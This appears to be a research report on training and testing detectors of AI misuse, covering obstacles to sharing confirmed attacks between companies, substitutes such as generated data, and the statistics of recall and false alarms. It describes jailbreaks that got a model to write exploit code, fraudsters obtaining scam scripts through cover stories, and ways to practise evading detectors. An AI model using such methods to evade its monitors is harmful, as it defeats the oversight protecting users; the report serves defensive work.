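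If 20 people send exactly the same messages asking for the bank script, and one of them is a fraudster, a detector that reads only the conversation must give all 20 the same score. It can flag them all and raise 19 false alarms, or flag none and miss the fraudster. More training data, real or generated, won't change this.

Even a correct label can do damage here. If investigators identified the fraudster from a Telegram post, and a developer added the fraudster's conversation to the training data as a confirmed attack, the detector would learn to flag the 19 honest trainers as well. Without information from outside the conversation, the company has to decide whether its policy allows giving the script to everyone who asks in those words, and label the conversation accordingly.

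## Why companies share few real attacks

Suppose the company in the bank example confirms the fraud and labels the conversation correctly. The fraudster may be using a rival's chatbot by the next day, and the rival could train its own detector on the conversation, but the company probably won't share it. The likely reasons are legal and commercial, and the public evidence is stronger for some than for others. The AI companies' industry body has named liability, competition law and commercial disadvantage as obstacles, while the role of privacy law is mostly conjecture based on what the law says.

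### Privacy, contracts and the law

The conversation contains personal data about the fraudster and the bank customers on the list. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Catching fraud on its own service is probably a compatible purpose. Giving the transcript to a competitor, which would keep it in a training set, is harder to defend. The company could remove the names first, but the customers' names are part of the evidence that the script isn't for training staff.

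In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communication services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages. Exceptions include cases where the user consents or the company needs to protect its own rights or property. Congress had messages between people in mind, and it is unclear how the Act applies to a conversation with a chatbot.

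The idea that these two laws discourage companies from sharing attacks is a conjecture. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and unclear law worsens the problem. The Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, doesn't mention privacy law there. But *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) names privacy as a reason data for training detectors is scarce in healthcare and finance. It adds that the few corporations with large logs of prompts and responses treat them as proprietary.

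Contracts can also prevent sharing. The AI company may have no transcript to share if the customer has a zero-data-retention arrangement, as the reseller that sold access to virologists did. Other business customers probably insist on limits too, because their staff type trade secrets into chatbots.

Contracts can also stop testers from sharing the attacks that companies solicit. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the terms of two bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's participants may not disclose a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt and response. These terms restrict the testers, so the companies may still be free to share the attacks. But a tester who finds that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's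 model might not be allowed to warn the competitor.

Some material is illegal to possess. US federal law forbids knowingly possessing images of child sexual abuse, so developers can't exchange a training set of them. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Detector developers might well have such an excuse, but they would have to rely on it every time they shared or received a file. The effect of these laws on sharing is again an inference, and they seldom matter for material such as phone-scam scripts.

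There is better evidence that competition law discourages sharing. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival companies share attacks and then agree on which requests to refuse or which users to ban, a court might conclude that they had agreed to limit what they sell. In June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clear guidance on both antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country, and AI companies employ many people from abroad. Meserole also asked when information that a company volunteers to a government agency might become public.

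### Liability, reputation and secrecy

A confirmed attack is evidence that the company's model helped a criminal, or at least that someone tried to use it for crime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks creates a record that could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A shared transcript would be such a record, outside the company's control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that companies have a reason to play down successful jailbreaks, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain the lack of a further response, but so could an overworked safety team.

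Disclosing attacks on a model can lead to its suspension, as happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with unusually strict cyber safeguards on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers reported prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

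The seriousness of the finding is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the report, as saying that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the administration described the source as a highly credible trusted partner. Whoever was right, one company's written finding kept another's newest product off the market for 19 days, which gives lawyers a reason to be wary of sharing such findings, both at companies that report attacks and at companies whose products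 are affected.

Companies may also worry that shared attacks would reveal what their detectors look for. Someone with a detector's training data could train a rough copy and practise evading it without risking a ban. This explanation is also conjecture. The closest public statement is in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which describes some planned tools and resources as too sensitive to publish because their contents could help someone do harm.

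Secrecy probably protects the detector less than it seems to. Anthropic has published long lists of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, so it evidently doesn't consider the categories secret. CNAS also describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that finds jailbreaks using only a system's responses, so an attacker with this method doesn't need the training data. Secrecy matters more for the attacks themselves, because anyone who reads a jailbreak that still works can use it.

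### One request under two policies

Even if a company received another's attacks, it might disagree with the labels. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware or other cyber context, so their training data would not label the bank conversation as an attack, although a fraud detector's training data would.

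Some labels also depend on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic treats searching for a software vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and as low-risk if they could. A correct label can therefore become wrong when a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic also blocks many requests to Fable 5 that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. If another company received a list of blocked requests and treated them all as attacks, it would learn about real attacks but would also adopt Anthropic's safety margin.

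This is the easiest barrier to get around. The recipient can ignore the sender's labels and have a language model relabel the text under the recipient's own policy, as Reflection AI did with Beam's conversations. Relabeling doesn't settle ambiguous requests, and it loses whatever the investigators knew from outside the conversation unless the sender includes a summary of the evidence.

### What companies share now

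The main arrangement between competitors is an information-sharing agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies took about a year to define its scope. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part.

They can share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks; threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A recipient may use the information only for listed safety purposes, which include improving systems that detect misuse and generating synthetic data for fine-tuning a model to close a known safety gap.

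In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories", and that the agreement covers artifacts as well as information about them. Members have therefore probably shared some attack prompts. The Forum doesn't disclose how many, whether they included whole conversations, or whether any came from confirmed misuse. The full agreement isn't public either, as a forum comment headed *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out.

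The scope seems to leave out much of the misuse that companies confirm most often. A gang that gets a scam script by telling a model a plausible story hasn't used a jailbreak, gained unauthorised access or needed a dangerous capability. Fraud, one of the few areas with many confirmed cases, may therefore fall outside all three categories. The Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams who work on the gravest risks and spares them information they can't use.

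Threat reports reach a wider audience but contain less material that could train a detector. Anthropic's report of September 2026 presents case studies from seven areas of harm. Anthropic also shared intelligence from these cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but did not specify what it sent. It hopes other developers will "recognize similar patterns on their own platforms", according to a WDBO story. OpenAI's reports also focus on cases. Google's reports, which Meserole cites, describe malware that calls a general-purpose AI model while running to write malicious functions on demand.

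Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse and summarized each account's activity. It later updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover warning signs that the analysis had revealed. Outsiders can learn from the study which techniques the attackers used, but they don't get the conversations, which Anthropic still has.

The Fable 5 episode led to two more channels. Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to hand over the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a technique on four questions:

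- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If a technique offers nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been rated serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today it would be at level 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

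A rating can help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it contains no text to train a detector on. The scale also gives companies a reason to keep the text private, because a technique that is already public gets the full score on the last question, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

| Channel | Who receives it | What they receive | Transcripts for training? |
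|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Six member companies | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Some prompts, probably; whole conversations unknown |
| Threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The public | Case descriptions and techniques | Not as a dataset |
| Anthropic's promises to the US government | Government agencies | Notice of jailbreaks and misuse, new safeguards, early copies of threat reports | Not promised |
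| Anthropic's severity scale | The public | A way to rate techniques | No |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anthropic, and any other company the finder tells | Solicited jailbreaks | Possibly, but no confirmed attacks |

The last channel relies on the person who finds a jailbreak, rather than the companies, to share it between developers. Anthropic set up the channel for Fable 5 and pays nothing for submissions, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement and report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Those developers may have no channel for receiving it. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes.

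### Substitutes for private transcripts

A developer who can't get another company's transcripts has several alternatives, which preserve different parts of what the attackers did.

| Substitute | What survives | What gets lost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid feeds, such as the one behind SusFactor | Exact wording of recent solicited attacks | Criminals' aims and how common each attack is | A subscriber could leak attacks that still work |
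| Published chat logs | Real users' wording and some of their aims | Proof of intent; anything newer than the collection | Personal details that the publishers failed to remove, which nobody can recall |
| Examples generated from descriptions | The technique, and the aim if the description includes it | Wording, and the ordinary work around the attack | Little for privacy; a detailed description can teach the attack |
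| Generated stand-ins for private logs | Topics and some of the style | Rare attacks, if the privacy protection is strong | Text copied from the originals |
| Sending the detector to the data | Everything, but only where the data already is | The recipient can't read the attacks that its detector missed | The host can study the detector |

Cheng and colleagues at IBM wanted to detect health advice in a deployed chatbot's answers, and they developed *Backprompting* to generate stand-ins for those answers. They took texts from public datasets, asked a language model what question each text might answer, put that question to the model, and kept the new answer. Each new answer has similar content to the original text but reads as if a chatbot wrote it.

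The old label may no longer be right for the new answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore used an existing classifier to sort the answers, and a program divided each group into 20 clusters of similar answers. A person labelled only the answer at the centre of each cluster, and the rest of the cluster got the same label. When the researchers checked 40 answers from each of three sources, between 87.5% and 100% of the labels were right.

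| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original texts only | 81.3% |
| Generated texts only | 82.1% |
| Both, in one step | 80.6% |
| Both, then only texts generated from examples of advice | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, not trained for this task | 81.6% |

These percentages fit a test set of 402 texts, so the first three versions differ by at most six texts. The two-step version did better than all three, but it also used the generated data differently, with harmless general content in the first step and health advice in the second.

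This result is encouraging for generated data, but it is only weak evidence that such data can replace private logs, because the originals came from public, labelled datasets and Cheng and colleagues had no production logs to compare with. Health advice is also easier to regenerate than an attack, since a model asked to recreate a harmful conversation would often refuse or write something harmless instead. Even so, only 18% of the answers generated from one dataset's examples of advice, and 54% from the other's, still counted as advice.

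If the originals were private conversations, the generated ones might repeat a customer's name or an unusual story. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard, limits this by adding random noise. Let *p* be the probability that the generated data contain some feature when the generator has never seen a certain person's conversations. If the generator does see them, the probability can be at most

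*e*^ε × *p*

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose ε is 1 and only one fraudster uses a new trick, which the generator would otherwise produce with a probability of 0.1%. Including the fraudster's conversations can raise this to at most 0.27%, so the trick will almost certainly be missing from the shared data. If ten people use it, the limit becomes *e*¹⁰ × *p*, or about 22,000 times *p*, which is no restriction at all. Strong privacy protection therefore hides a new attack while it has few users, when a warning would be most useful to other companies.

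Companies can avoid this problem by sharing the detector instead of the attacks. One company could give another its classifier, and the second could run it on confirmed attacks and return only the recall and the false-positive rate. The second company could also train the classifier further and return the updated version, though a trained model can memorise pieces of its training text. This works better for text classifiers than for probes, since few companies would hand over the model that a probe monitors.

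Companies may hesitate to let rivals study their detectors, so a government body is a more plausible host. Anthropic has already let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its safeguards. CNAS proposes a permanent process in which this centre and the National Security Agency would receive jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. Each developer would learn where its safeguards fail without seeing conversations from other companies' users. But the proposal covers jailbreaks, so it too would miss a fraudster who uses a plausible cover story instead of a jailbreak.

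### When sharing techniques is enough

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies should share datasets routinely, as makers of self-driving cars share crash data, and that an independent organisation should eventually host the shared data for training classifiers. A company with little traffic would gain most, since it may never see enough misuse to train on. They believe that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples, which suggests that the shared dataset needn't be large.

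For jailbreaks, the evidence favours sharing techniques along with a handful of examples. Within three weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. *Rapid Response* and Sangfor's system likewise turned a few observed attacks into effective training data. Companies may also come to depend less on one another's discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met a goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined.

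Attacks without a jailbreak may be harder to recreate from a threat report. Another developer can learn from the report that rocket builders asked about a failed test flight, and a generator can produce many such questions. But the generator is less likely to reproduce the weeks of ordinary engineering around them. Reflection AI's probe did much worse on deployment and vendor conversations when it was trained only on generated conversations, and the lack of such context may be one reason.

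Another company's transcripts would only partly fill the gap, because real data helps most when it comes from the service where the detector will run. Pooling transcripts would also do little to catch attackers who split their work between companies, unless the companies also shared account details, which privacy law makes the hardest part to share.

The case for pooling real attacks is strongest for fraud and long cyber operations, where companies have confirmed cases and the surrounding conversation matters. A few dozen varied transcripts, with names replaced by invented ones, could be more useful than a large archive of jailbreaks. The case is weakest for biological weapons, because there are almost no confirmed attacks to pool and the text itself could be dangerous.

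A company with confirmed misuse cases could measure how well case descriptions substitute for transcripts in training a detector, without sharing any transcripts. One team would write descriptions like those in threat reports. A second team, with no access to the conversations, would generate attacks from the descriptions and train a detector on them. The company would train another detector on the original conversations, test both on later cases from different attackers, and publish the difference in recall at the same false-positive rate.

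## Whether to use scarce confirmed attacks for training or testing

A company that has confirmed 20 attacks can train its detector on them or keep them for testing. The detector learns nothing from attacks kept for testing, but if the company trains it on the 20 attacks, its score on them no longer shows how well it would catch attacks it wasn't trained on.

Some indirect uses count as training too. A developer who generates variants of a confirmed attack and trains on them can no longer use the original as an independent test. Attacks also lose their independence, more gradually, when a developer compares ten versions of a detector on the same 20 attacks and releases the best scorer, which may just happen to suit those 20.

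### The case for each use

The results of Checkervarty and *Rapid Response* suggest that training on real attacks helps most in the service they came from, and that even a few can help a lot. A gang that got a usable scam script will probably come back for another. If the company saves the first transcript for evaluation instead of training on it, it leaves its customers exposed to a method it already knows about.

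A few dozen transcripts can also be too small a share of a large training set to have much effect. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on 1,041,072 labelled passages, about 20 per conversation. Thirty confirmed attacks of that length would add about 600 passages, or less than 0.1%. The developer would probably have to give them extra weight or use a generator to produce more examples like them.

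The case for testing is that a developer can generate more attacks for training, but needs real ones to show that the generated attacks resemble them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a perfect result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. The requests that cause failures might be almost absent from the test and very common in deployment.

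Kaur also compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, though a company's confirmed attacks are a small private collection.

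Even a handful of test attacks can expose a problem, because a miss is more informative than a catch. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a detector's recall is 95% or 80%. A miss is 4 times as likely if recall is 80% (0.20 / 0.05), while a catch is only 1.19 times as likely if recall is 95% (0.95 / 0.80), so it takes about eight catches to offset the evidence from one miss.

### What a perfect score proves

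If a detector's true recall is *r*, the probability that it catches all of *n* independent attacks is *r*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the recall at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

*r*ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

The last column below gives the equivalent bound when the detector misses one attack.

| Independent attacks | Lower bound if it catches all | Lower bound if it misses one |
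|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 53% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 30 | 90.5% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a shortcut for the same calculation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has never occurred in *n* operations, its true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. They recommend the rule for *n* above 30. By this rule, a detector that catches 100 attacks out of 100 could still be missing 3% of attacks.

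*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) rearranges the formula to find how many tests a developer needs. Its example is software that estimates the ages of shoppers buying restricted goods. To show with 95% confidence that the software catches at least 95% of underage customers, a developer has to test it on about 59 of them without a miss. Showing at the same confidence that it catches at least 99.5% takes about 598.

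Few companies have that many independent cases. At OpenAI's published rate of roughly two disrupted networks a month, 30 networks would take about 15 months to collect and 59 about two and a half years. Both the attacks and the detector would have changed by then.

### Counting attackers instead of transcripts

These bounds assume that each attack is an independent trial. Suppose a company has 100 transcripts from 8 actors, and the detector catches either all of an actor's transcripts or none of them. Then *n* is 8, and a perfect score gives a lower bound of 69%, rather than the 97% it would give for 100 independent transcripts.

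Most cases fall somewhere in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale, from clusters that count as a single observation to clusters whose members are all independent. The correction for judges who share errors also works for clusters. In Kaur's version, the effective number of examples is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the average number of examples per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within a cluster. With 12.5 transcripts per actor, a correlation of 0.1 makes the 100 transcripts worth about 47 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth about 15.

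This gives a rough idea of the correlation's effect, but Kaur advises against putting the result into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A statistical model that includes the correlation is safer. Of the methods tried in the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model of the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

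Related sessions can make a test result much less certain. At the strict threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 77% of the roughly 374 harmful sessions from the security company Gray Swan. If those sessions were independent, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points. The researchers kept related sessions together in their calculation and got 6.0 points, the standard error expected from about 49 independent sessions. Generated attacks have the same problem, since the 2,145 generated conversations in the test set form only 290 groups.

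A developer who divides confirmed attacks between training and testing should put everything from one actor on the same side. Otherwise the detector may catch the test transcripts because it has learned that actor's favourite phrases. Splitting by account isn't enough, because one actor can have several accounts. The Russian drone team had nine. If several actors use the same purchased script, everything from that campaign should go on one side. Cunningham and colleagues did this with solicited attacks, testing only on people whose exchanges were not in the training data.

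The same reasoning applies to someone who rewords a request 100 times in response to refusals. Kaur counts the 100 attempts as one trial, because each depends on the last.

With only eight actors, a fixed split leaves too few for either training or testing. If four go into the test set, even detecting all four gives a lower bound of just 47% on the detection rate. The developer could instead train eight detectors, leaving out a different actor each time, and test each detector on the actor left out. Fomin did this with whole datasets instead of actors. The developer could then train the final detector on all eight actors.

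This uses every transcript for both training and testing, but the results apply to the training method rather than the released detector, which nobody has tested on a new actor. The eight detectors also share most of their training data, so their results aren't fully independent. The approach is reasonable for a probe that takes hours to train, but expensive for a large classifier.

### Why testing also needs harmless production traffic

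A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, so a test with only attacks can't show whether a detector is usable. Suppose a service has 10 attacks per million conversations and its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. In every million conversations, the detector flags about 500 harmless ones. Even if it also catches all 10 attacks, only about one flag in 51 is an attack, and the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001% for half the flags to be attacks.

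By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm to establish a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, the general model GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but they calculate that its true rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million. Production traffic is the only realistic source of enough harmless examples, although some unnoticed misuse will be mixed in.

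Published evaluations rarely show how a detector's results depend on the share of attacks in the test set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors for AI agents that had been hijacked by planted instructions or behaved abnormally. In test sets that also contained normal examples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share.

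Abbasi and colleagues then calculated precision, the share of flags that are attacks, from recall, the false-positive rate and an assumed base rate:

precision = base rate × recall / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real attack it caught. Changing only the share of hard negatives among the harmless examples moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. At 10 attacks per million, by the same formula, the detector would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every attack it caught. A developer can use the formula to calculate precision at any base rate, but needs to measure the false-positive rate on traffic like its own.

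### How a high AUROC can hide a useless detector

*Beyond AUROC* tested how detectors perform when the harmless examples used to set their thresholds come from an unrepresentative source. The researchers tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals and a simpler one that looks for improbable text, using four open models and 12 families of published jailbreaks. They set thresholds to flag 5% or 1% of harmless prompts, using either 200 tidy instructions from the curated dataset Dolly or real users' prompts from ToxicChat.

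The thresholds set using the curated prompts were much too low. The detector that compares each prompt with a set of reference prompts was supposed to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but it flagged 12% to 27% of those in ToxicChat, depending on the model. Equally small samples of real prompts led to fewer false alarms, so the small sample size wasn't the main reason.

On Llama 3, thresholds based on real prompts brought the same detector's false alarm rate close to 5% and revealed the attacks it had missed.

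| Attack family | AUROC | Recall at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of suffix attack | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Persuasive rewriting by Llama 2 | 0.922 | 40.5% |
| Rewriting by PAIR | 0.956 | 82.8% |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.975 | 75.2% |
| Average of all 12 families | 0.962 | 74.2% |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.918 and still catch almost no attacks at a low false-positive rate. If every attack scores above 91.8% of harmless prompts and below the other 8.2%, the AUROC is 0.918, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. The scores on Llama 2 were bunched in much this way, and recall on the suffix attack jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

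At the 1% threshold, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 42% recall on any model. Even 1% is 20 times the false-positive rate in the example above. On Llama 3, the improbable-text detector had an average AUROC of only 0.595, so a developer choosing by average AUROC would have discarded it. Yet it caught every suffix attack at the 1% threshold, while the other four caught none.

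The test used published attacks by people who weren't trying to get past these detectors, and public chat logs in place of a company's traffic, so the exact numbers may not carry over to confirmed misuse. But *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also reports a gap between AUROC and recall. Its monitor for AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.957, caught 64% of attacks at a false-positive limit of 5%. The researchers had decided beforehand that anything below 80% would be a failure.

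Developers also need to choose the threshold before the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues do something similar with the positive cases. They adjust the threshold until the software catches every underage customer in the test, then count how many adults it stops. They warn that this can make the software look more reliable than it is.

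Their method also gives unusual cases a lot of influence. In one simulation with 600 underage customers, a single outlier helped push the threshold so far that only 71% of adults got through without a check, compared with 77% in a test with 1,500. One strange confirmed attack could do the same to a misuse detector. Once a company has used confirmed attacks to choose a threshold, it also can't use them as an independent test of that threshold.

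### Testing on each attack before training on it

A company can get some of the benefits of both training and testing by running its current detector on each new confirmed attack, recording the score, and only then adding the attack to the training data. Over time, these scores show how often the detector catches actors who were not in its training data. Unlike a fixed test set, the record stays up to date as attackers change their methods.

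Each result applies only to the detector version running at the time. Twenty results collected over a year might cover a dozen versions, so their average describes the company's past detectors better than its present one. The company also can't use those attacks to compare later versions, because those versions have trained on them. If the detector itself found the attacks, the results will overstate how well it catches them.

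Scoring a transcript takes almost no time, so a company can do it even in an emergency. Checking whether the update worked is harder. If the company trains on every example it has of a new method, it has no real attacks left to test on. It could generate variants for the test, as *Rapid Response* did, but then it would again depend on generated attacks to represent real ones.

The alternative is to wait until more attackers use the method and hold back some of their attacks for testing. If a new method accounts for five attacks a day, as in the earlier example, and the detector misses them all, waiting two weeks for a better test would let through about 70 more. Few companies would accept that while a fraud gang was active, and it would be indefensible if the attacks involved a dangerous pathogen.

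In urgent cases, the company should record the first score, train on all the confirmed attacks, and test on the next actor who tries the method. It can still check the update on harmless traffic before release, since that doesn't use up any confirmed attacks.

### What a fair comparison would need

No published study seems to have compared real, generated and mixed training data by testing detectors on confirmed attacks. A fair comparison would train three versions of the same detector on the same number of attacks. For example, one could learn from 600 confirmed attacks, another from 600 generated ones, and the third from 300 of each.

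Matching the sizes of the real and generated training sets matters most when the sets are small. With one of Checkervarty's generators, the average AUROC of probes that detect high-stakes situations rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.85 with 80, and was 0.84 with 590. Comparing 30 real attacks with 3,000 generated ones would therefore confuse the effect of the attacks' origin with that of their number. Hawkins and colleagues also attribute part of the variation in their tests on unseen jailbreak types to differences in training set size.

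Comparing detectors trained on sets of equal size would measure the value of each example, but it removes the main advantage of generated data, which is that a developer can make more of it. To show which approach a company should choose, a second comparison should let each version of the detector use all the data its developer could realistically obtain.

The real and generated attacks should be of the same types, as in the experiment proposed for SusFactor. They should also come from about the same number of independent sources, so 600 real attacks by 60 actors should be compared with 600 attacks generated from about 60 separate objectives.

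All three versions should train on the same harmless conversations from production. The experimenters would use a second harmless sample to set each version's threshold so that all three have the same false-positive rate, and a third to check the actual rates.

The test attacks should be confirmed cases from actors who first appeared after the training data ended. Investigators should find as many of these cases as possible without using any of the detectors.

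The experimenters would repeat the training with different random seeds and samples of attacks, because a single run can be misleading. In *Beyond AUROC*, the detector's recall on the suffix attack ranged from 0% to 100% on Mistral when the researchers changed only its reference prompts. The settings the detector's developers released ranked first or second by average AUROC among about 50 runs on every model.

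However, more runs can't make up for a small test set. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 90% recall from 80% at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 75 independent attacks if the better detector catches everything the worse one does, and about 200 if the two detectors' misses are unrelated. Cyber misuse is probably the best place to start, since Anthropic had enough detail to study 832 banned accounts from a single year. Even if many of those accounts shared owners, Anthropic could train on the earlier actors and might still have enough later ones for the test.
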